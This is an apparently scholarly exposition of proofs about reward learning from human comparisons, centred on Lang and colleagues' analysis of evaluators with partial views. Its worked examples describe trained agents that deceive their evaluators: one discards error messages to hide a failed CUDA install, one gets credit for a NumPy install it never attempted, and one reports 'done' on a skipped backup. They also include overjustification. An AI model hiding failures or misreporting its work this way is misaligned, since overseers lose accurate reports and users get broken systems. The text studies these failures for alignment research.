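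The evaluator's job changed even more. In 2017, contractors could play an Atari game for five minutes and then judge a clip of under two seconds in which all the action was visible. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). Leike and colleagues listed tasks that unaided people could not evaluate, such as writing machine code, managing a corporate network or introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects may appear only much later. A synthetic evaluator cannot replace people on such tasks because it needs access to a true score. Adding white lines to the picture doesn't help either when the evidence is in a file nobody opened or won't appear until a later season.

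## Proofs about what feedback reveals when the evaluator sees everything

A proof can establish how much any learning algorithm could learn from a given kind of feedback, whereas an experiment tests one reward model at a time. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked which reward functions would still be possible after unlimited feedback. If two reward functions predict exactly the same feedback, no amount of it can distinguish them. This is a problem only if optimising them would lead to different behaviour.

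If an evaluator sees two whole trajectories and compares them by the logistic rule of the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of their choices determine the return of every trajectory, up to one constant added to all of them. This is enough to determine the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate this result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* as the starting point for their work on evaluators who see less.

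### From choices to returns

Here the probability P of preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is the logistic function of β(G₁ − G₂), where G is the return and β is a positive number that sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better trajectory. The proof has three steps:

1. The logistic function can be inverted, so each choice probability gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(G₁ − G₂).
2. Dividing by β gives the difference between the two returns.
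3. Setting the return of any one trajectory to zero then fixes all the others, because their differences from it are known.

Suppose trajectories A, B and C have true returns of 5, 3 and 2, and β is 1. The evaluator prefers A to C 95.3 per cent of the time and B to C 73.1 per cent of the time. The odds are 20.1 and 2.72, with logarithms of 3 and 1. If C is set to zero, A is worth 3 and B is worth 1. All three values are 2 too low, and no comparison can reveal this because the evaluator's choices depend only on differences in return.

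The error does not affect decisions. A policy's expected return is an average over trajectories, so adding a constant to every trajectory's return changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. Suppose one policy always produces B, while another produces A 40 per cent of the time and C otherwise. Their true expected returns are 3 and 3.2, and the recovered ones are 1 and 1.2, so the second policy is better by 0.2 in both cases.

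### Harmless and harmful freedom

Knowing the returns does not settle the reward at each step. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a change called potential shaping never alters which policies are best. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and replaces the reward R with

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. States that end the task must have a potential of zero. Along a trajectory, the potential added on entering a state cancels the one subtracted on leaving it, and only the potential of the starting state remains.

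For example, a robot walks from a starting point to a corridor for a reward of 0, and from there to its goal for a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the return is 9. If the corridor has a potential of 5 and the other states have 0, the rewards become 4.5 and 5. The return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The second reward function rewards the robot earlier, which may make learning easier, but it favours the same behaviour.

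Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole trajectories leave the reward undetermined in exactly two ways. The reward can be changed by potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and it can take any value on steps that no trajectory can reach. Neither change affects the best policy in that environment. Comparisons of fragments of every length would also rule out the potential shaping. Comparing a single step with an empty clip would reveal that step's reward directly.

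In practice, evaluators usually compare clips of equal length, and these comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a constant can reverse the goal of a task. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the best policy takes the shortest path to the exit. Adding 2 to each reward makes it +1, and the best policy then avoids the exit for as long as possible.

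In a task that never ends, the same constant is harmless because it is equivalent to potential shaping with the same potential in every state. This equivalence fails if the task can end, because the terminal state must have zero potential. Knox and colleagues suggest that this weakness may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often make every episode the same length.

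### Noise, data and coverage

The proof requires an evaluator who sometimes picks the worse trajectory, and does so less often as the gap in return grows. A logistic evaluator behaves this way, so the frequency of its errors reveals the size of the gap. An evaluator who always picked the better trajectory would reveal only the order A, B, C. That order fits a return of 3 for B, but it also fits 4.5, in which case the policy that always produces B would beat the gamble worth 3.2. The synthetic evaluator in Seaquest made no errors, so its choices could not reveal the size of the gaps.

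Even when nothing is random and the evaluator makes no errors, comparisons of short clips may not reveal which behaviour is best. In an example based on one by Knox and colleagues, an agent can leave a room at once for a reward of −4 or take a two-step route. The route is better if each step has a reward of −1, but leaving at once is better if each step has a reward of −3. An evaluator who compares single steps without error gives the same answers in both cases, preferring any step on the route to the immediate exit.

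If the evaluator's errors don't follow the formula the analyst assumes, the estimated returns will be distorted. Suppose the evaluator answers at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the analyst uses the plain logistic formula. The analyst would then estimate the gap between A and C as 2.28 instead of 3, and the gap between B and C as 0.89 instead of 1. These estimates imply a gap of 1.40 between A and B, but direct comparisons of A and B give 1.68. With enough data, the analyst could tell from this mismatch that the formula was wrong, but not which formula was right.

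The scale of the noise matters less. If β is unknown, the answers determine the differences in return only up to a positive multiple, and that multiple does not change which policy is best. It does matter when developers weigh the reward against something else, as in language model training, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

Unlimited data is a much stronger assumption. With only 20 comparisons of A and C, A has a 38 per cent chance of winning all of them, which would make the best-fitting gap infinite. Developers rarely collect even 20 comparisons of the same pair. They rely on a neural network to pool evidence from similar trajectories, and the proof does not cover how well that works. Leike and colleagues note that with infinite data from the right distribution, even a lookup table could store the correct reward function, so the practical question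 is how well the model generalises.

The data must also cover every trajectory that a policy might produce. A task with two possible actions at each of 20 steps has over a million action sequences. If no comparison includes trajectory A, the data don't constrain its return, however precisely they determine the gap between B and C. A policy trained on the learned reward model may then produce A because the model arbitrarily assigns it a high return, much as policies trained on frozen reward models in Atari found behaviour that those models overrated.

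### Do people add up rewards?

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic rule is false in practice, but they consider it optimistic because real evaluators are likely to cause problems at least as bad. Knox and colleagues question the more basic assumption that people judge a clip by its total reward.

A delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. In two clips, it starts five steps away. It drives two steps towards the destination in the first clip and two steps away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but most people would probably prefer the first.

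Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When nothing is random or discounted, the regret of a clip σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where V* is the highest return obtainable from a state. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Using regret in the logistic formula gives a 98 per cent chance that the evaluator prefers the first.

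To test this, the researchers taught online workers the rules of a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and earned or lost smaller amounts depending on the road, coins and roadblocks. After removing workers who seemed to misunderstand the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On answers not used for fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model did better, but neither model predicts people well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of about 57 per cent. Ties account for some of that loss, because no model can score below 0.69 on them.

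With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always produced them. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without them that model did worse than a policy that moves at random. But these results come from one small game whose rules the participants had just learned. Judging by regret requires an evaluator to recognise good play, and that becomes less realistic as tasks get harder.

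If people judge by regret, the first step of the proof recovers differences in regret, and an analyst who mistakes them for differences in return will learn the wrong reward. In a task without randomness or discounting, the negative regret of a single step is r + V*(s′) − V*(s), which is the true reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential. With unlimited comparisons of clips of every length, the mistake would therefore leave the best policy unchanged. This is not guaranteed if the dataset is small or the clips are all the same length. The regret and return models predict the same preferences if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of a task without randomness. Two complete answers to the same prompt come close to that case.

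### Demonstrations leave more open

Demonstrations show which actions a person chose, but reveal less about how much better those actions were. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues, who credit this problem to Ng and Russell's work of 2000, rule out the zero reward by assuming that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the best actions, so an action the person never takes must be worse. Many reward functions still remain: if someone always takes the motorway, it could be better than the side road by 1 or by 1,000. The demonstrations are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, since that policy is the same under all the remaining reward functions.

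A demonstrator who makes logistic errors reveals more, just as a noisy evaluator does. The demonstrations still don't determine potential shaping or how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results. The second ambiguity becomes dangerous when developers use the reward in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, for rewards of 4 and 0. Rewards of 0 and 4 have the same average and would explain the demonstrations equally well. If X has a probability of 90 per cent in the new environment, the action's average reward is 3.6 under the first version and 0.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned value can be any number wherever the probabilities have changed. Their result doesn't apply if rewards depend only on the current state and action, because the ambiguity then disappears.

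All of this assumes that the analyst knows how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that converts a reward function into a policy. Behaviour reveals only what the two produce together. Someone who eats a biscuit every afternoon may like biscuits and act sensibly, or may want to stop but lack self-control. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

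Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because the planner can account for their behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. In one absurd explanation, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another reverses both parts of a sensible explanation, so the person has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible, and it is about as simple as the original. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and it holds only for languages that they consider reasonable. They conclude that any method needs assumptions about people's rationality or goals that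 behaviour alone cannot supply.

Comparisons have this problem too, because answering a question is also behaviour. The choice probabilities for A, B and C fit returns of −5, −3 and −2 equally well if β is −1, meaning that the evaluator tends to pick the worse trajectory. The proof excludes this case by requiring β to be positive. That is a modest assumption when people can see and understand both clips, and much weaker than assuming that they could perform the task nearly perfectly themselves.

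### What the evaluator has to see

The proof by Skalse and colleagues concerns a fully observable environment, but reward modelling does not require one. Christiano and colleagues defined reward over the policy's observations and actions, and noted that in a partially observable environment the reward might have to depend on the whole sequence of observations, which a recurrent neural network (one with a memory) could process. Leike and colleagues formally described the environment as partially observable.

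The key assumption is that the evaluator sees everything relevant to the judgement. An evaluator who cares only about how a robot's backflip looks doesn't need to see the forces in its joints, but one who also wants the joints to last does. In the more general model of Lang and colleagues, evaluators form beliefs about what happened from what they observe. The result for whole trajectories is the special case in which they observe everything and have no doubt about what happened.

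A better reward model cannot make up for what the evaluator cannot see. Suppose A and C differ only in a file that the screen does not show. The evaluator has no reason to prefer either and chooses each half the time, so the proof's first step gives a difference of zero, although the true difference is 3. Developers could give the reward model the file, but they would still be training it on answers that treat A and C as equal.

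## Proofs about what training learns when the evaluator sees only part

People who cannot see something that matters usually guess. If an installation log ends after the first of two packages, its reader will form some opinion about what happened to the second, and that opinion will affect whether they prefer this log to another. Lang and colleagues modelled this guessing mathematically and worked out what standard reward modelling would learn from the resulting preferences. Given unlimited data, it learns to score behaviour by how good it looks to the evaluator. If the policy that looks best is not the best one, then compared with the best policy, it makes the evaluator overestimate it more, or it performs worse in exchange for being underestimated less, or both.

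### How the evaluator fills the gaps

In the model, the policy sees the full state at every step, while the evaluator sees only an observation of it. For a trajectory s, the evaluator sees a sequence of observations, O(s). The evaluator cares about the true return, G(s), which depends on what actually happened, but has to infer what happened from O(s).

The belief B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to trajectory s after seeing the observations o. These probabilities form the belief matrix **B**, which has a row for each possible sequence of observations and a column for each possible trajectory. Every row adds up to 1. Multiplying a row by the true returns gives the return that the evaluator expects after seeing those observations:

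$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The evaluator then compares two observation sequences by the usual logistic rule, with expected returns in place of actual ones:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\mathbf{B}G)(o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(o')\big]\Big)$$

Suppose a log could have come from a trajectory worth 1 or one worth −5, and the evaluator considers both equally likely. They then value the log at −2, the average. With β = 1, they prefer it 88 per cent of the time to a log that plainly shows a result worth −4. If the first log came from the trajectory worth −5, an evaluator who knew this would prefer it only 27 per cent of the time.

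The beliefs may be accurate or badly wrong, as long as each row adds up to 1. If each row puts all its probability on the correct trajectory, the model reduces to the fully observed case.

### What standard training maximises

The evaluator's choices depend on the returns they expect after seeing O(s) and O(s′). Standard reward modelling instead treats each choice as a comparison of actual returns, and fits a return function G̃ whose differences explain the choices. With unlimited data, inverting the logistic function, as in the fully observed case, therefore gives a G̃ that matches the evaluator's expected return up to a constant.

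Lang and colleagues call this learned function the observation return:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (\mathbf{B}G)(O(s))$$

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π with the highest average observation return, J_obs(π), instead of the highest average true return, J(π), as it should. Both are weighted averages of the trajectories' true returns. J weights each trajectory by how often the policy produces it, while J_obs uses the probability the evaluator assigns to it, averaged over everything the policy does. A policy can therefore score well if it leads the evaluator to believe that good trajectories happened when they seldom do.

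The inversion requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same. If a state's appearance varies at random, each choice probability is an average of logistic functions over the possible views. This differs from the logistic function of the average, so inverting the choice probability no longer gives the expected return.

### Overestimates and underestimates

For a single trajectory, the evaluator's error goes one way or the other:

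$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

E⁺ is the overestimation error and E⁻ is the underestimation error. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the trajectories that policy π produces. In the simplest case, every answer is right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0), and the evaluator accepts or rejects it. Ē⁺ is then the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and Ē⁻ is the share that are right but rejected.

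The two failures compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that π has a higher average overestimation error than π_ref and also a higher observation return: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- **Overjustification** means that π has a lower average underestimation error than π_ref but also a lower true return: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

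Giving evaluators more accurate information can be part of a failure when it takes time or effort away from something more valuable. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets their adviser for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan the next steps. If they spend the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about what the student has done, but the planning never happens.

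### Why one of the failures must occur

Theorem 4.5 in the paper compares a policy π* that has the highest possible true return with a policy π_obs that has the highest possible observation return. It assumes that observations are deterministic, that π* does not also maximize observation return, and that π_obs does not also maximize true return. Under these assumptions, π_obs exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

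The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. For every trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the observation return minus the true return. The same is true of the averages for any policy:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Compared with π*, the policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must be larger too. Subtracting one policy's equation from the other's gives

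$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] > 0$$

If two numbers have a positive sum, at least one of them is positive. If the first bracket is positive, both overestimation and the observation return have increased, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, both underestimation and the true return have decreased, which is overjustification.

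### Hiding a failed installation

The main example is an AI agent that installs software in a user's terminal while the evaluator reads the log. The agent should first install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. It can run the CUDA installation normally, or it can add a short instruction, `2>/dev/null`, that discards any error messages. The states have these rewards and observations:

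| State | Reward | New message in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | none |
| Drivers installed | 1 | success |
| CUDA installed, normal logging | 10 | success |
| CUDA installed, errors discarded | 10 | the same success message |
| CUDA failed, normal logging | −5 | error |
| CUDA failed, errors discarded | −5 − r | none |
| Finished | 0 | none |

The number r ≥ 0 is the extra harm the evaluator sees in a hidden failure. The agent takes three actions, and the return is the plain sum of the rewards. CUDA always fails without the drivers and succeeds with probability p when they are present.

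If the log reports the drivers and then nothing more, either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or CUDA failed and the agent hid the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let p_H be the evaluator's probability that the agent hid an error. The evaluator's expected return for this log is

$$(1 - p_H) \cdot 1 + p_H \cdot (-4 - r) = 1 - p_H(5 + r)$$

A successful installation also looks the same with and without error messages, but both versions are worth 11, so it doesn't matter which one the evaluator guesses. For simplicity, Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log.

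There are six policies to consider. Three of them skip the drivers and never come out best, either in fact or in appearance. The others install the drivers and then stop, try CUDA with normal logging, or try CUDA with errors discarded. Their true returns are:

- **Stop:** 1
- **Log errors:** 11p − 4(1 − p) = 15p − 4
- **Hide errors:** 11p − (4 + r)(1 − p)

Trying to install CUDA is worthwhile if 15p − 4 > 1, that is, if p > 1/3. Hiding errors never raises the true reward, and lowers it by r whenever the installation fails.

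The observation returns give a different ranking. Logging errors looks exactly as good as it is. Hiding them looks just as good when CUDA installs, so only the failures matter. A logged failure looks like −4 and a hidden one looks like 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding errors therefore looks better when

$$1 - p_H(5 + r) > -4, \quad\text{or}\quad p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who is 80 per cent sure that a silent log conceals an error still rewards the agent for hiding errors, because a silent log leaves some chance that nothing went wrong and an error message leaves none. The threshold falls as the evaluator cares more about hidden failures, to 50 per cent when r = 5 and 20 per cent when r = 20, and it doesn't depend on the chance of success.

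The table gives the returns for r = 1, with the highest in each row in bold.

| Setting | Stop | Log errors | Hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, true return | 1 | **3.5** | 3 |
| p = 0.5, observation return if p_H = 0.5 | −2 | 3.5 | **4.5** |
| p = 0.5, observation return if p_H = 0.9 | −4.4 | **3.5** | 3.3 |
| p = 0.1, true return | **1** | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| p = 0.1, observation return if p_H = 0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | **−0.7** |
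| p = 0.1, observation return if p_H = 0.9 | −4.4 | **−2.5** | −2.9 |

When CUDA has an even chance of installing and the evaluator is only moderately suspicious, training produces the policy that hides errors. Its average overestimation error is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, compared with zero for the policy that logs them, so this is deceptive inflation. With a more suspicious evaluator, the policy that looks best is also the best one, so training produces it and the theorem does not apply.

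When CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious evaluator mistakes stopping for a hidden failure and underestimates its return by 5.4. Training then produces a policy that attempts the CUDA installation with normal logging, although it will probably fail, because the evaluator rates a visible error above no output. This overjustification lowers true return by 3.5. Training with a moderately suspicious evaluator produces a policy that hides errors. That policy both inflates the evaluator's estimate and exhibits overjustification, since overestimation rises from 0 to 2.7 and underestimation falls from 3 to 0.

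As long as CUDA has some chance of installing, stopping never looks best to the evaluator, however suspicious they are. If the agent tries CUDA and discards the errors, the log will either show a success or be the same as if the agent had stopped. Hiding errors therefore looks better than stopping, by p(10 + p_H(5 + r)). For any p between zero and one third, standard training cannot find the best policy, whatever the evaluator's level of suspicion.

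### Verbose logging

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time normal logging shows only errors, so a successful NumPy installation produces no message. The agent can add a `--verbose` option that also shows successes, but the evaluator dislikes the long output.

Leaving out the reward for Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with verbose logging 5 − r, and a failure −1. If the log is silent about NumPy, the evaluator believes with probability p_D that the agent installed it quietly. Stopping after Python is actually worth 0 but looks worth 5p_D. Verbose logging looks as good as it is, p(5 − r) − (1 − p). Stopping looks better than verbose logging when

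$$p_D > \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}$$

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3. The best policy is to install quietly, which is worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for verbose logging. If the evaluator is trusting, with p_D = 0.9, stopping looks worth 4.5 and a quiet attempt only 1.75. Training then produces an agent that never tries to install NumPy but gets credit for installing it. If p_D is 0.1, verbose logging looks best, and the agent gives up 0.5 in true return to show that it did the work.

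Stopping always looks at least as good to the evaluator as attempting the quiet installation, because the attempt produces either the same silence or a visible error. The quiet installation therefore never looks best unless it is certain to succeed. Training produces an agent that does nothing if the evaluator is more trusting, or one that fills the log with unwanted output if the evaluator is more sceptical.

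### The predictions in small training runs

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by running the training procedure. Their evaluator was a program that followed the belief model exactly. They gave the reward model the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct trajectories, rather than individual answers. The reward model was a list of numbers, one per state, which they fitted by logistic regression over 113,400 updates. They then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards.

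They held p at 0.5 and varied the penalty r and the evaluator's beliefs. In the CUDA example, the policy switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the formula predicted. The NumPy example matched the prediction in all but four settings, where the policy used verbose logging although the formula predicted that it would stop. They also ran four settings ten times each, including two with p = 0.1 or a very trusting evaluator. In each setting, all ten runs ended with the same policy.

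The four misses may come from the form of the reward model. In the proof, the learned return can be any function of the whole trajectory, but this reward model had to add up a fixed number for each state. Such a sum can reproduce the observation return exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example. There, an error after installing Python would have to lower the return by 1 + 5p_D compared with stopping, because stopping gets credit for a NumPy installation that may not exist. An error at the start would have to lower it by only 1. A single number for the error state cannot match both drops, and a compromise makes stopping look worse than it does in the theory.

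The runs confirm that a simple learner reaches the result the algebra predicts. They are not evidence that people form beliefs this way, because the program that gave the feedback was built from the belief model.

### Direct preference optimisation

The argument extends to direct preference optimisation. Lang and colleagues cite a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh (2023) about inverse preference learning, a more general method that converges to a policy that maximises an implicit reward. This reward matches the evaluator's judgements as closely as possible. If the evaluator judges from partial observations, the implicit reward gives the observation return, and the same two failures follow.

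Language model training usually includes a KL penalty, so the final policy does not maximise the observation return alone. The comparison in the proof still holds, because it applies to any two policies. The penalty is zero for the starting model, so a policy that scores better on the full objective must have a higher observation return than the starting model. If its true return is lower, it exhibits at least one of the failures relative to the starting model. A strong penalty limits these failures, but it also limits improvement in true return.

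### An evaluator who knows the policy

The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour, knows how the environment works, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5 and r = 1, such an evaluator would know that a hiding policy always attempts the installation. If CUDA does not appear in the log, they would be certain that the installation had failed and would value the log at −5. The policy's average is then 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is its true return. The evaluator would value the same log at 1 if it came from a policy that always stops.

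Lang and colleagues prove this for every policy, even when observations are random. The evaluator may still be wrong about a particular trajectory, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. With no observations, the evaluator could work out the policy's expected return and report that.

The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic. An evaluator would have to know what a neural network does in every situation and update that knowledge as training changes the network. An evaluator who knew that much would hardly need to observe its behaviour. But the result shows that incomplete observations cause these failures only when the evaluator also has wrong expectations about the policy. In the main model the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed, whereas a real evaluator who discovered a few hidden errors would become more suspicious. In the CUDA example, this suspicion would lead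 to the best policy if p were 0.5, but to a pointless installation attempt if p were 0.1.

### Deception without intent

In this model, deception is defined by its results. Lang and colleagues base their term on a definition by Park and colleagues, who describe deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. A policy can show deceptive inflation without representing the evaluator's beliefs or aiming to change them. Reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to discard errors because doing so earned more reward. Other researchers, including Ward and colleagues (2023), reserve the word "deception" for intentional cases. The argument for using it here is that the evaluator is equally misled whether or not the agent intends it, but evidence of deceptive inflation is not evidence that a system has a hidden plan.

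The definitions also classify some behaviour in ways that readers might not expect from the names. One of the paper's examples has four options, A to D, where A looks the same as B, and C looks the same as D. Suppose they are worth 10, −100, 4 and 2, and the evaluator considers both members of each pair equally likely. Choosing A then looks worth −45, because the evaluator may mistake it for B, while C looks worth 3. Trying for D sometimes leads to B by accident, so training produces a policy that chooses C. This policy is better than it looks and explains nothing to anyone, but it counts as overjustification because it has a smaller underestimation error than A and a lower true return. The evaluator can also overestimate the best available policy, as happens in another version of the example.

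In another example, training can produce a policy that hides even a bad start it did not choose. If an episode begins in a bad state, visiting a rewarding state next would reveal that start, while going straight to the end would leave the evaluator unsure how the episode began. When the bad start reduces the total reward enough, the trained policy goes straight to the end and gives up the extra reward.

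### Objections to the model

Replacing the logistic choice rule with a more realistic one would not remove the basic problem. Lang and colleagues show this with an example of three actions, where the results of the second and third look the same to the evaluator. The second always gives its own result, while the third occasionally gives the result of the first by accident. Suppose the third action is the best. Since the evaluator cannot distinguish its usual result from that of the second, any consistent pattern of answers gives the two results the same learned reward. If this reward is higher than that of the first result, training favours the second action, which never gives the first result by accident; if it is lower, training favours the first action. The evaluator therefore cannot steer training towards the third action by answering differently, even if they could report their expected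 returns as exact numbers.

A more serious criticism is that the theorem reveals very little about beliefs, because the same argument works for any incorrect return function, whatever caused the error. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in this more general form. It defines a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J and shows that moving from the best policy to the best-looking one increases this error by at least as much as it reduces the true return. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, the error grows by 1.5 and the true return falls by 0.5. The theorem therefore classifies failures without predicting how often they occur or how much harm they do. Those predictions come from the belief matrix, as with the threshold of 5/6, and are only as accurate as the beliefs in it.

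Those beliefs are easy to write down when one probability describes all of the evaluator's relevant doubts. Lang and colleagues deliberately chose tiny examples to isolate a cause they expect to operate in much larger systems, with logs of thousands of lines. Li and colleagues object that hand-specified beliefs do not carry over to agents that work in free-form language. In a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) concede that people do not form probability distributions over whole sequences of states. They assume instead that people judge behaviour by how strongly they believe each of several features is present, such as whether an installation succeeded.

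This change also addresses the objection that evaluators often lack time or skill rather than access. Someone may read every line of a proof and still not know whether it is correct. In the feature model, evaluators can hold false beliefs even when they see the entire trajectory, so the gap between observation return and true return can come from a lack of ability as well as from not seeing everything.

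*RLHS*, a 2025 paper on training with simulated hindsight, argues that the model of Lang and colleagues counts only the user's benefit during the interaction and leaves out what happens when the user later acts on what they learned. It treats mistaken predictions about these consequences as a separate problem from partial observability. The distinction is useful in practice because showing the evaluator more of the log would not reveal what happens later. Formally, though, one could extend the trajectory to include later events and treat them as events the evaluator has not yet observed.

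The model also assumes that the policy sees everything and the evaluator sees only part, but in practice each may know things the other doesn't. For example, a user may know from a colleague that the new software doesn't work, while the agent has no way of finding out. The model also assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it is not. The model leaves out such systems, along with agents that write their own progress reports, because they influence the evaluator's beliefs through what they say.

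The assumption of unlimited data usually favours the method under study, but here it has the opposite effect. A reward model trained on enough answers about every trajectory has to reproduce every mistake the evaluator makes. With fewer answers, it has to generalise, and it may have access to information the evaluator lacked. Lang and Forré note that developers could show evaluators only trajectories they can judge correctly. A reward model that learned from clear successes and visible failures might then give a hidden failure a low score, because it can read the state of the machine. But it might equally learn to reward the absence of an error message, which fits the same answers.

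## Proofs about what can be recovered when the evaluator's view is modelled

Standard reward modelling treats each answer as a judgement of what happened, but the evaluator judges what they think happened. Developers who knew what the evaluator thought had happened could correct for the difference. Lang and Forré illustrate this with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If developers know the evaluator believed the grasp was real, they can still infer from the approval that the evaluator values grasping, and reward real grasps in later training.

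Lang and colleagues asked what this correction can recover when developers have unlimited comparisons and know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. In some environments, it recovers enough to find the best policy. In others, many return functions fit the comparisons equally well, and some of them reward harmful behaviour.

### One view, two outcomes

Suppose an agent is asked to back up a file. It can make the backup, skip it, or refuse the task. The screen shows "done" whether the agent made the backup or skipped it. A backup is worth 4, a skipped backup −4 and a refusal 0. An evaluator who sees "done" believes with probability 0.75 that the backup exists, and so expects a value of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2.

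Unlimited comparisons between "done" and a refusal reveal this gap of 2. Developers who also know the figure of 0.75 can write 0.75x + 0.25y = 2, where x is the value of a backup and y the value of skipping it. That is one equation with two unknowns, and it has many solutions:

| Return function | Backup made | Backup skipped | Refusal | Expected value of "done" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 4 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
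| Equal values | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reversed values | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Lang and colleagues call a return function feedback-compatible if it would lead the evaluator to the same choices, with the same probabilities, as the true one. All three rows qualify. Standard training would learn the equal values, which give the agent no reason to prefer either action. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs but settled on the reversed values would skip every backup, so modelling the evaluator can produce a worse policy. Lang and colleagues give their own example in which some feedback-compatible return functions lead to worse policies than standard training does.

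### The ambiguity

Their Theorem 5.2 describes all the feedback-compatible return functions at once, using two sets.

The kernel of the belief matrix, written ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that leaves all the evaluator's expectations unchanged. In the backup example, raising the value of a backup by 1 and lowering the value of skipping it by 3 is such a change, as is any multiple of it, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

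A return function is realisable if it comes from giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards along each trajectory, discounted if applicable. The matrix **Γ** computes these sums, and the set of realisable returns is its image, im **Γ**. Trajectories often share states, so changing one trajectory's return usually changes others too.

The ambiguity is the overlap of these sets. A return function G̃ is feedback-compatible exactly when

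$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

where G is the true return function and c is a constant. The proof starts as in the fully observed case. Inverting the logistic function shows that **B**G̃ and **B**G can differ only by a constant. Each row of **B** adds up to 1, so subtracting that constant from G̃ removes it from the evaluator's expectations as well. What remains of the difference between G̃ and G has no effect on any expectation, which puts it in the kernel, and it is realisable because both return functions are.

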